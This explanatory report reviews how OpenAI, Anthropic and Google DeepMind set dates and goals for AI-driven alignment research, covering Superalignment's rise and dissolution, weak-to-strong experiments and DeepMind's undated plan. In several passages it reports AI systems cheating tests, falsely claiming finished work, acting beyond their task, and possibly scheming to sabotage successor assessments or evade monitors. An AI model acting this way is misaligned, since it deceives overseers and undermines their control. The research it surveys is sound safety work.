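# Dates and deadlines in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans for AI-driven alignment research

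## AI-driven alignment research and the kinds of date a plan can contain

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a research problem because developers train a large neural network on huge amounts of data and reward the behaviour they want, instead of programming that behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand how the resulting system works. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, splits the problem in two. Goal alignment concerns whether a system tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment concerns whether it keeps to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unlike anything in its training. Pachocki's example of a partial failure is a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents kept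 to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of their training.

Several leading developers expect AI systems to do much of the research on alignment. AI-driven alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems propose ideas, run experiments or judge results, with varying degrees of human direction. An automated alignment researcher would be an AI system that does this research about as well as a human researcher.

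Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), its co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman and also became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, while Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

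### Why developers want AI systems to do the research

Much alignment training depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated better. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. For example, a reviewer who can tell whether a summary of a short article is accurate may be unable to tell whether a long, intricate program contains a concealed flaw. If the reviewer approves the program anyway, training rewards the flaw. The problem is worst for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

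The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that alignment may require a great deal of research in a short time, while human researchers are few and work slowly. A company with one good automated alignment researcher could run thousands of copies of it day and night, if it had enough computers.

Pachocki adds a scientific reason. Alignment depends on how a system generalises, meaning how it applies what it learned in training to new situations, and no satisfactory theory of this exists. He thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki say that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside them.

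### The bootstrapping idea

If people cannot supervise a superintelligence, they might still manage to supervise something about as capable as themselves, and then get its help with the next system up. This is the bootstrapping idea, and it was OpenAI's approach in 2023. In outline it goes like this:

1. Researchers build an AI system of roughly human level and align it using methods that people can still check.
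2. They run many copies of it, and the copies do alignment research.
3. They use the results to align a somewhat more capable system, and test whether they have succeeded.
4. The new system joins the research workforce, and the cycle starts again.

Much depends on the first step, and OpenAI's plan for it had three parts. AI systems would help people judge work too hard for people to judge alone, which researchers call scalable oversight. OpenAI would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

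Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, put the idea more formally. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In their model, development is a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and produce an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where "scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The structure resembles a proof by induction. There is a starting assumption, that Agent 0 is not scheming, and a repeated step, which works only if each new agent is close enough in ability to the last one.

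Unlike a step in an induction, though, each step here gives a probability rather than a proof. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Real assessments would not be independent, since a scheming agent that passed its assessment could tamper with the research on its successor.

The plan could fail because of sabotage of that sort. It could also fail because nobody finds a method that works, though the researchers would then at least know they are stuck. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a third failure, in which the agents are not scheming but the research contains errors that nobody notices, and a company deploys a misaligned system believing it is safe.

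Their argument depends on how hard the work is to check. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear right answers. Others require harder judgements, such as what a set of honesty tests implies about a much stronger model in a situation nobody can safely stage. Where human judgement is unreliable, training an agent on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to people, and the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. Agents may also make mistakes no human colleague would, such as saving a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it.

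Current models already give some reason for this worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. However, those errors were fairly easy to catch, and the argument is about errors that would be hard to catch.

The evidence for narrower tasks is more encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes experiments in which AI systems tried to fix known faults in other models. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it nearly matched the production version's score on Petri, an automated audit of a model's behaviour. Directions from human researchers did not improve the results. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs for possible cheating, and none of the confirmed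 attempts ended up as a reported method. The experiments are roughly a small-scale version of the bootstrapping plan's third step, but the AI systems had a known fault to fix and a score to aim at. Bowkis and colleagues expect that condition to be missing when it matters most.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that the plan's end point, fully automated alignment research, is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the final automated researcher would itself be the last piece of alignment work that people did. If they got it wrong, they would have no later chance to correct it. Conitzer calls relying on this a "Hail Mary", though he favours getting some help from capable AI. His objection is strongest against a complete handover. It is weaker against a plan in which people still choose the questions and judge the answers,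 provided they can follow the work, which Conitzer doubts they could do if progress became very fast.

### Why timing matters

Alignment research and research on making models more capable require overlapping skills. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning work, such as writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power and obtaining good data. A system that can do a week of competent alignment research can probably also do a week of capabilities research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the converse point that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

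An automated AI researcher is a system that does AI research, on both capabilities and alignment. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI calls a more limited system a research intern. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI shortens to RSI, is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

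So capabilities may begin to advance faster at the same time as AI becomes useful for alignment research, and there are reasons to think capabilities would gain more from AI's help. A developer can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again, but nobody can directly measure whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm. Pachocki says that current training methods already improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress in safety will keep pace.

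AI-driven alignment research can therefore succeed only between the point when systems become good enough to help and the point when they become too capable for people to check their work. A plan's date for the first point is little help in judging whether there will be enough time before the second.

Pachocki's history of the field suggests that developers would find it hard to finish alignment work before building stronger systems, because advances in alignment have tended to come from advances in AI generally. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This became possible only when developers built models that reason in writing. But he also reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less as its models improve, so more capable systems can also make safety tools less reliable. Pachocki concludes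 that developers should use automated research for alignment and also coordinate to slow down where necessary.

### Four kinds of date

A target date is the date by which a developer says it aims to do something. For example, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it doesn't have one by then, it will have missed its target, whatever the reason.

A forecast date is a date by which someone expects something to happen, without committing to make it happen. Most public dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are forecasts. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though each company and leader defines it differently. (Amodei and Anthropic prefer the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is above expert level in most fields and can work autonomously.) Hassabis expects that AGI could appear by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis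 prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), a French news report on his interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. If AGI appears in 2035 instead, he will have been wrong, but he will not have broken a commitment.

The same date can be a target or a forecast, depending on how it is worded. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki described March 2028 as an "internal belief" about how much of OpenAI's research might be done by AI systems at that point, which is closer to a forecast than a target.

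Under a capability trigger, a developer commits to act when a model reaches a stated ability, whatever the date. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments, and over the following week the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. A trigger still works if progress comes sooner than expected, but it depends on tests that detect the ability in time, and it does not by itself advance the alignment research.

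The last kind is a deadline for publishing a document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, sets a deadline of December 15, 2026 for publishing a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators with deep access to AI companies. This kind is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the document was published on time, but a company can meet such a deadline without making any model safer.

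### What makes a date checkable

A date can be checked only if the plan defines the result due by then. "An automated AI researcher" is not yet a defined result, because it is unclear whether a system would count if a person had to correct it every afternoon, or if it ran good experiments but chose poor questions. OpenAI's description of a research intern is more definite because it includes the length of the tasks, but it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed at them.

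Anthropic defined its goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weak points, more tightly. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set the goal in February 2026 with a target date of January 1, 2027, and completed it on October 6, 2026. To meet the goal, internal red-teaming had to find more than the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay people for discovering ways around the safeguards. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

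It also matters who does the measuring. Anthropic ran and judged the red-teaming comparison itself, and OpenAI's statement that it has built a research intern rests on what it calls "our measurements". Outsiders could in principle be the judges. When OpenAI set its four-year goal for superintelligence alignment in 2023, it said that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved, but it named no person or body to decide whether that had happened.

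The remaining requirement is a consequence for missing the date, such as a pause in training that the company has promised or a fine from a regulator. The dated goals in Anthropic's roadmap carry neither. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls them "not hard commitments" and says that the company will openly grade its own progress, so the penalty for missing a goal is a poor grade that Anthropic gives itself in public.

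## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's four-year goal for superintelligence alignment

OpenAI planned to use AI for alignment research before it set a date for doing so. In August 2022 three of its researchers, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described the company's plan in *Our approach to alignment research*. They wanted to train AI systems with human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate other AI systems, and eventually to do alignment research. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they expected one to be very hard to find. So they aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, which they considered more practical.

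They gave no date, writing that they did not know when OpenAI's models would be capable enough to contribute meaningfully. They wrote that the existing models were not, and that it was important to start ahead of time.

The plan assumed that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could gradually shift from doing the research to reviewing AI systems' work. OpenAI had a little evidence for this, since people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments on them. But summaries are much easier to check than research papers.

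The plan also assumed that a system good enough to help with alignment research would be easier to align than AGI. Leike, Schulman and Wu admitted that this might be false, because the least capable model that could help might already be dangerous if badly aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems.

### The announcement of July 2023

Less than eleven months later, on July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist. This time OpenAI set a date. The goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027.

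OpenAI set this target date alongside a forecast that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". Methods finished on the target date would be ready with time to spare if superintelligence arrived in 2029, but late if it arrived in 2026. In a footnote, OpenAI said it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and had therefore chosen to aim at superintelligence, the harder problem, instead of AGI.

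OpenAI said that other people at the company were working on misuse, economic disruption, bias and overreliance on AI, which were outside the team's remit. Leike later explained that "core technical challenges" meant general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with some set of human values. Which values to use, and how society should choose them, was a separate question.

OpenAI planned to reach the four-year goal through its bootstrapping plan, starting with an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it was not guaranteed to succeed. In a footnote, OpenAI said that success depended on convincing the machine learning and safety community. It added that if it could not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would at least let the company and the wider community plan appropriately.

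OpenAI did not qualify its promise of resources in this way. It said it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute is processing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was the largest investment in alignment ever made and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

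### Leike's timetable

Leike explained the deadline more fully that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. He said the team had picked four years because it wanted an ambitious goal that still felt achievable and would be useful even if AI progressed very fast.

He then worked backwards from mid-2027. The automated alignment researcher would have to be mostly finished after three years, by mid-2026. By mid-2025, the team would need techniques it trusted to align such a system, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. This left about two years for the open research problems, and about one year at the end for the automated researcher to help work out how to align something much smarter than itself.

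The plan depended on other people making models capable enough to do research. Leike expected that to happen anyway, and saw his own job as making such a model trustworthy. The team had already tried to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found that it was "just not smart enough". Leike said that if no model was good enough after four years, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If progress was much faster, the team might not have four years and would have to change the plan. The July 2027 date was therefore less firm in Leike's account than on OpenAI's website, since it could move earlier or later depending on how quickly models improved.

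Filan asked what would happen if capable models arrived on schedule but the alignment research turned out to be harder than expected. Leike replied, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," adding that the team was accountable to it. He said the next step would depend on the state of the world, and might be to find more time or change the approach. He conceded that this was a "pretty high-level answer".

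He worried most about a less obvious failure, in which a company has a capable system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still uneasy, and each week of delay costs a billion dollars in revenue. The company waits a week, then another, and the experts' tests remain inconclusive. To avoid this, he argued, researchers need to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is. He also said that his own team could not be the auditor because it was not independent of OpenAI.

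### A researcher that people could trust

Leike pictured handing over research one type of task at a time, as opposed to replacing one employee at a time. He wanted AI systems eventually to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, and simple arithmetic shows why he aimed so high. If people still have to do a fraction *f* of the work, and the AI systems do the rest almost instantly, total output can grow by at most

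1 / *f*.

Even a few tasks that only people can do limit the gain from automating the rest. At 90% automation, the increase is at most tenfold. At 99% it is at most a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold.

Leike expected the field in general to automate ordinary machine-learning work. His team would concentrate on judgements particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. Alignment experts disagree even about which directions are most promising.

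Leike also addressed the worry that automation would speed up capabilities research just as much. The alignment community is much smaller, he said, so if both communities benefit equally, alignment gains more. That is true if "equally" means the same number of extra workers. With 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, adding the equivalent of 10,000 to each group would move the ratio from 1:10 to nearly 1:1. But if AI makes everyone in both groups ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 1:10. The outcome depends largely on how a company divides its compute, which is why the 20% pledge was so important to the strategy, which Leike described as turning compute into alignment.

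Filan raised a difficulty that OpenAI had admitted in 2022. An AI system that can do original alignment research has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment. Such a system already sounds dangerous, and if people can align it, it is not obvious what they still need it for. Leike replied that nobody knows in which order these skills appear as models grow, so researchers should measure them separately. They could test how much a model helps with research, and also how well it lies or could copy itself out of the company's computers. He added that much useful work comes in small pieces, such as suggesting the next experiment after a finished paper, and a model doing those pieces doesn't need long-term goals of its own.

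Filan was not quite satisfied, because much of the difficulty of alignment research lies in deciding what to do next. Leike answered that people could put the broader goal in the model's instructions and reward suggestions that looked better to them than their own ideas, without waiting years to see how each project turned out. The training signal would then be human approval of research directions. Bowkis and colleagues' later argument about errors that look right to reviewers applies directly to this step, and Leike's answer does little to address it.

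He did have a way to look for some of those errors. Take a piece of work, plant a subtle flaw in a copy of it, and train a model to tell the two versions apart. Then ask the model to write a critique of the flawed copy, and count how often it mentions the flaw. The difference is the discriminator-critique gap:

gap = accuracy at picking out the flawed version − rate of reporting the flaw in critiques.

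A large gap means that the model can detect problems it doesn't report, so people who rely on its critiques will miss them. A small gap is somewhat reassuring, but Filan pointed out that the process might still settle on critiques that merely sound good to people. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed testing for it by training a model to deceive and seeing whether the oversight methods caught it. The model's secret goal would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase.

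### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's main published experiment came out in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. They had no superhuman model to test this on, so they moved the whole problem down a level and let a small model stand in for the human supervisor. It went like this:

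1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This was the ceiling.

If the student simply copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. But a large model has already picked up a great deal from its original training on text, and the hope was that poor labels would be enough to show it which task to do. To measure this, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

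PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, then the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite being trained on weak labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. They were tested on a set of chess puzzles and 22 language benchmarks, which covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The remaining task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train the chatbot, so this task is the closest to real alignment work.

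| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | About half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student's confidence raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels helped, but most of the gap remained |

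Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, and Burns and colleagues note that it isn't obvious why this should happen. They got the large improvement on language tasks from a small change to the training, adding a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. This made the student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

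The chess result bears most directly on OpenAI's plan because it is a small test of bootstrapping. Burns and colleagues added two models of intermediate size between the smallest model and the largest, and each model labelled examples for the next one up. In chess, this worked clearly better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. It helped only slightly on language tasks and didn't help in reward modelling.

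The results were worst on the task that most resembles alignment. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and they found that none of their improvements worked consistently across all three kinds of task. They presented the methods as evidence that the problem was tractable, but did not recommend using them yet.

When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit its supervisor's errors. In reward modelling, stopping training at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR. But finding that point required the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have.

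Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their version of it. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas little in a large model's training today would teach it how a small model goes wrong. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a much easier shortcut to learn when the supervisor is human. Their models were also trained on a great deal of text by people who perform these tasks at human level, and no such text exists at a superhuman level. Both differences would make the 2023 results too optimistic.

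Later theory partly supports this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model beats its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate and only as confident as its accuracy justifies, and the student should not train for too long on the teacher's labels. Anthropic returned to weak-to-strong supervision in its own experiments in 2026.

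OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also offered $10 million in grants for outside research (*Superalignment Fast Grants*). Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment. Topics included weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight. In the announcement, OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive "within the next 10 years", a slightly looser forecast than "this decade".

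All of this was early work on the techniques Leike wanted by mid-2025, but the team no longer existed by then.

### The team's end in May 2024

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing. According to Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in directing the Superalignment team after that month. Leike, its other leader, then ran the team alone.

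Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week. On Tuesday, May 14, 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced his departure, Leike posted "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). That Friday, he explained why in posts quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

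Sutskever gave no such reasons. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial.

The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the reorganisation started before either leader's departure became public. About 25 people were still on the team, and Kahn reports that OpenAI reassigned them within the company.

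One reasonable argument for spreading safety researchers across a company is that it puts them close to the models that matter. Google and Meta had made similar changes. Critics answered that a separate team is the best way to make sure safety work gets resources and a voice in decisions. Leike said his team had lacked one of those resources, compute.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was willing to delay releases for safety reasons. They also described a different approach, which Kahn summarises as putting much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe. The four-year goal had been about those future models.

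### What became of the 20%

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team the compute it had promised. Kahn's half-dozen sources knew the team's work and spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. They said the team received far less than 20% through the normal quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

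Five sources said the trouble got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which had cost the team its most influential advocate. Another said the trouble had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The sources are anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said under his own name. It also fits a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, which, according to Tech Brew's summary, found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

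Whether this broke the promise depends on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, which OpenAI never told the team, according to one of Kahn's sources. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The pledge might have meant 20 units a year, or 80 over the four years. It might instead have meant 20 units in total, split into either 5 a year or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the last. Under that last schedule, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the problem very little compute until July 2026, and the 1% to 2% in *The New Yorker*'s report would have been enough up to then.

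The pledge also covered only computing capacity "secured to date". Leike told Filan that this meant everything OpenAI had access to or had ordered by July 2023, which was "really a lot". It excluded anything OpenAI bought later. If the company's capacity then grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount each year would be only 2% of the new total.

A team of 25 may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first year. Leike himself had said that the team still had to work out how to use it wisely and might need much less. But the team was asking for more compute than it had, and OpenAI was refusing. A vague pledge that leaves most of the compute until the end also fits poorly with Leike's timetable, under which the research problems had to be solved by mid-2025.

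That summer, politicians asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the percentage was. Their letter was published by the office of Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on July 31, 2024 that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV. He said OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this on social media the next day.

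OpenAI has a point about the team, since the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. However, the announcement dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described OpenAI's work on the safety of current models as separate and additional. By August 2024, OpenAI was describing the purpose as safety in general, which could include testing a chatbot before release, and the period as "multiple years" instead of four. This promise is much easier to keep, but to check even this one, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it has gone to safety work since then, and what OpenAI counts as safety.

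### July 2027 after the team

OpenAI's announcement was still on its website in September 2026, with no note withdrawing or renewing the July 2027 deadline or reporting progress towards the goal. The deadline has not yet passed, but the team that set the goal no longer exists, and neither does the arrangement under which Leike felt accountable for it.

Leike's intermediate dates have passed, and OpenAI's later plans suggest that it fell behind them. He wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI's newer targets were an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline for solving the whole problem. Leike had allowed for this kind of delay if models weren't capable enough, reasoning that the danger would also come later, but not for a shortage of compute, because the pledge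 was meant to prevent one.

Researchers left as well. Schulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2022 plan, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported in August that he had left OpenAI less than three months after taking over. Wu, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had also left by the end of August, according to Fortune (2024). Together with Leike, Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information, at least six of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication.

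It is less clear who has led OpenAI's alignment research since Schulman. In September 2024 Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new "mission alignment" team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity and did not replace Superalignment. OpenAI has since disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, and Achiam became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in 2026 about OpenAI's alignment plans, but that doesn't by itself mean he leads its alignment research.

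## 2025 to 2026: Google DeepMind's safety plan, which gives no dates

OpenAI set a July 2027 deadline, but Google DeepMind's plan gives no target dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a 145-page explanation of how the company means to prevent AGI from seriously harming humanity. It defines AGI as a system that performs as well as someone in the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on two dangers: people misusing such a system, and the system knowingly doing harm that its developers didn't intend. It sets out assumptions about how AI will develop instead of a timetable.

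### What the plan assumes

Shah and colleagues are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that it will be developed by 2030. That is weaker than a forecast. They aren't predicting 2030, only saying that the company should be ready in case. The forecasts they review help to explain why they didn't settle on a year. When researchers surveyed AI experts about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date with a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. An estimate that moves 13 years from one survey to the next is a poor basis for a schedule. (Hassabis has been more definite in interviews.)

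Shah and colleagues also assume that AI won't stop improving at human level. In chess, for example, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. They found no principled reason why other abilities should stop there. Like OpenAI, they therefore expect unaided human supervision to become inadequate, and want AI to help with it.

AI research may also speed itself up. To see when this could happen, they use a model from economics of how research effort turns into better software:

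(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort going into it, and the left-hand side is the rate at which A grows. θ is a constant, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ reflects how much extra effort helps. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power c. Better software gets more research out of the same machines, so I = cA, and the equation becomes

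dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A is above 1, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With an exponent of 1.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

So a runaway speed-up depends on whether λ/β is above 1, and the evidence is thin. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In the other areas of software that Shah and colleagues mention, such as computer vision, the middle estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also overestimates growth by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by assuming that nobody buys more chips. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway speed-up is plausible enough to plan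 for.

Their remaining assumption allows them to plan without a timetable. They expect AI's general abilities to improve fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. In one study they cite, researchers could predict overall benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of models going from guessing to more than 90% accuracy on a single task in one step. If progress is this smooth, the company can test its safeguards on each new model and correct them before the next.

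But the assumption ties AI abilities to inputs such as research effort, not to calendar time. If AI systems take over the research, that effort rises sharply, and abilities could improve greatly within a short time without breaking the assumption. Shah and colleagues accept this and answer that AI would have to speed up the safety work too, so correcting the plan along the way depends on AI doing a good share of the correcting.

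### Safeguards that can be used at any moment

Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them, because powerful AI might come soon. This favours methods that fit the way Google already trains and runs its models. One is amplified oversight, their name for scalable oversight. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Another is layered monitoring, in which a system that uses little compute checks everything a model does and passes the most suspicious cases to one that uses more. They think slower research, such as work on the theory of agents or formal proofs, is also worth funding, but they leave it out of the plan because it may not be ready in time.

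This approach handles surprises better than OpenAI's did. If powerful AI had arrived in 2025, Leike's team would have been halfway through its schedule, with the main research problems barely solved. A company that already has workable monitors can at least use them.

"Quickly" may be optimistic, though. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that adding probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to Google's live products was a complex change that touched many parts of the company's systems. They add that it helped to have started well before the probes were needed.

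A method that is available at any moment may also not be good enough. Shah and colleagues call the 2025 plan a research agenda with many open problems. At the time, interpretability could not yet be used for what they most wanted, such as catching a misaligned model that tries to pass its tests. They also warned that the simplest argument for a model's safety, that it is too weak to do severe harm, might soon stop applying. Because the company has set no dates for closing these gaps, outsiders can't tell whether it is behind.

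### What the plan expects AI to do

Shah and colleagues discuss AI doing safety research mostly in their summary, their introduction and the chapters on scope and assumptions. In the summary, they write that their approach is "not primarily targeted at" building a system that can do this research, though it could be adapted to do so. In the introduction, they contrast their approach with OpenAI's 2022 plan. They agree that alignment research should be automated when feasible, but see automation as a way to go faster "rather than as the primary aim".

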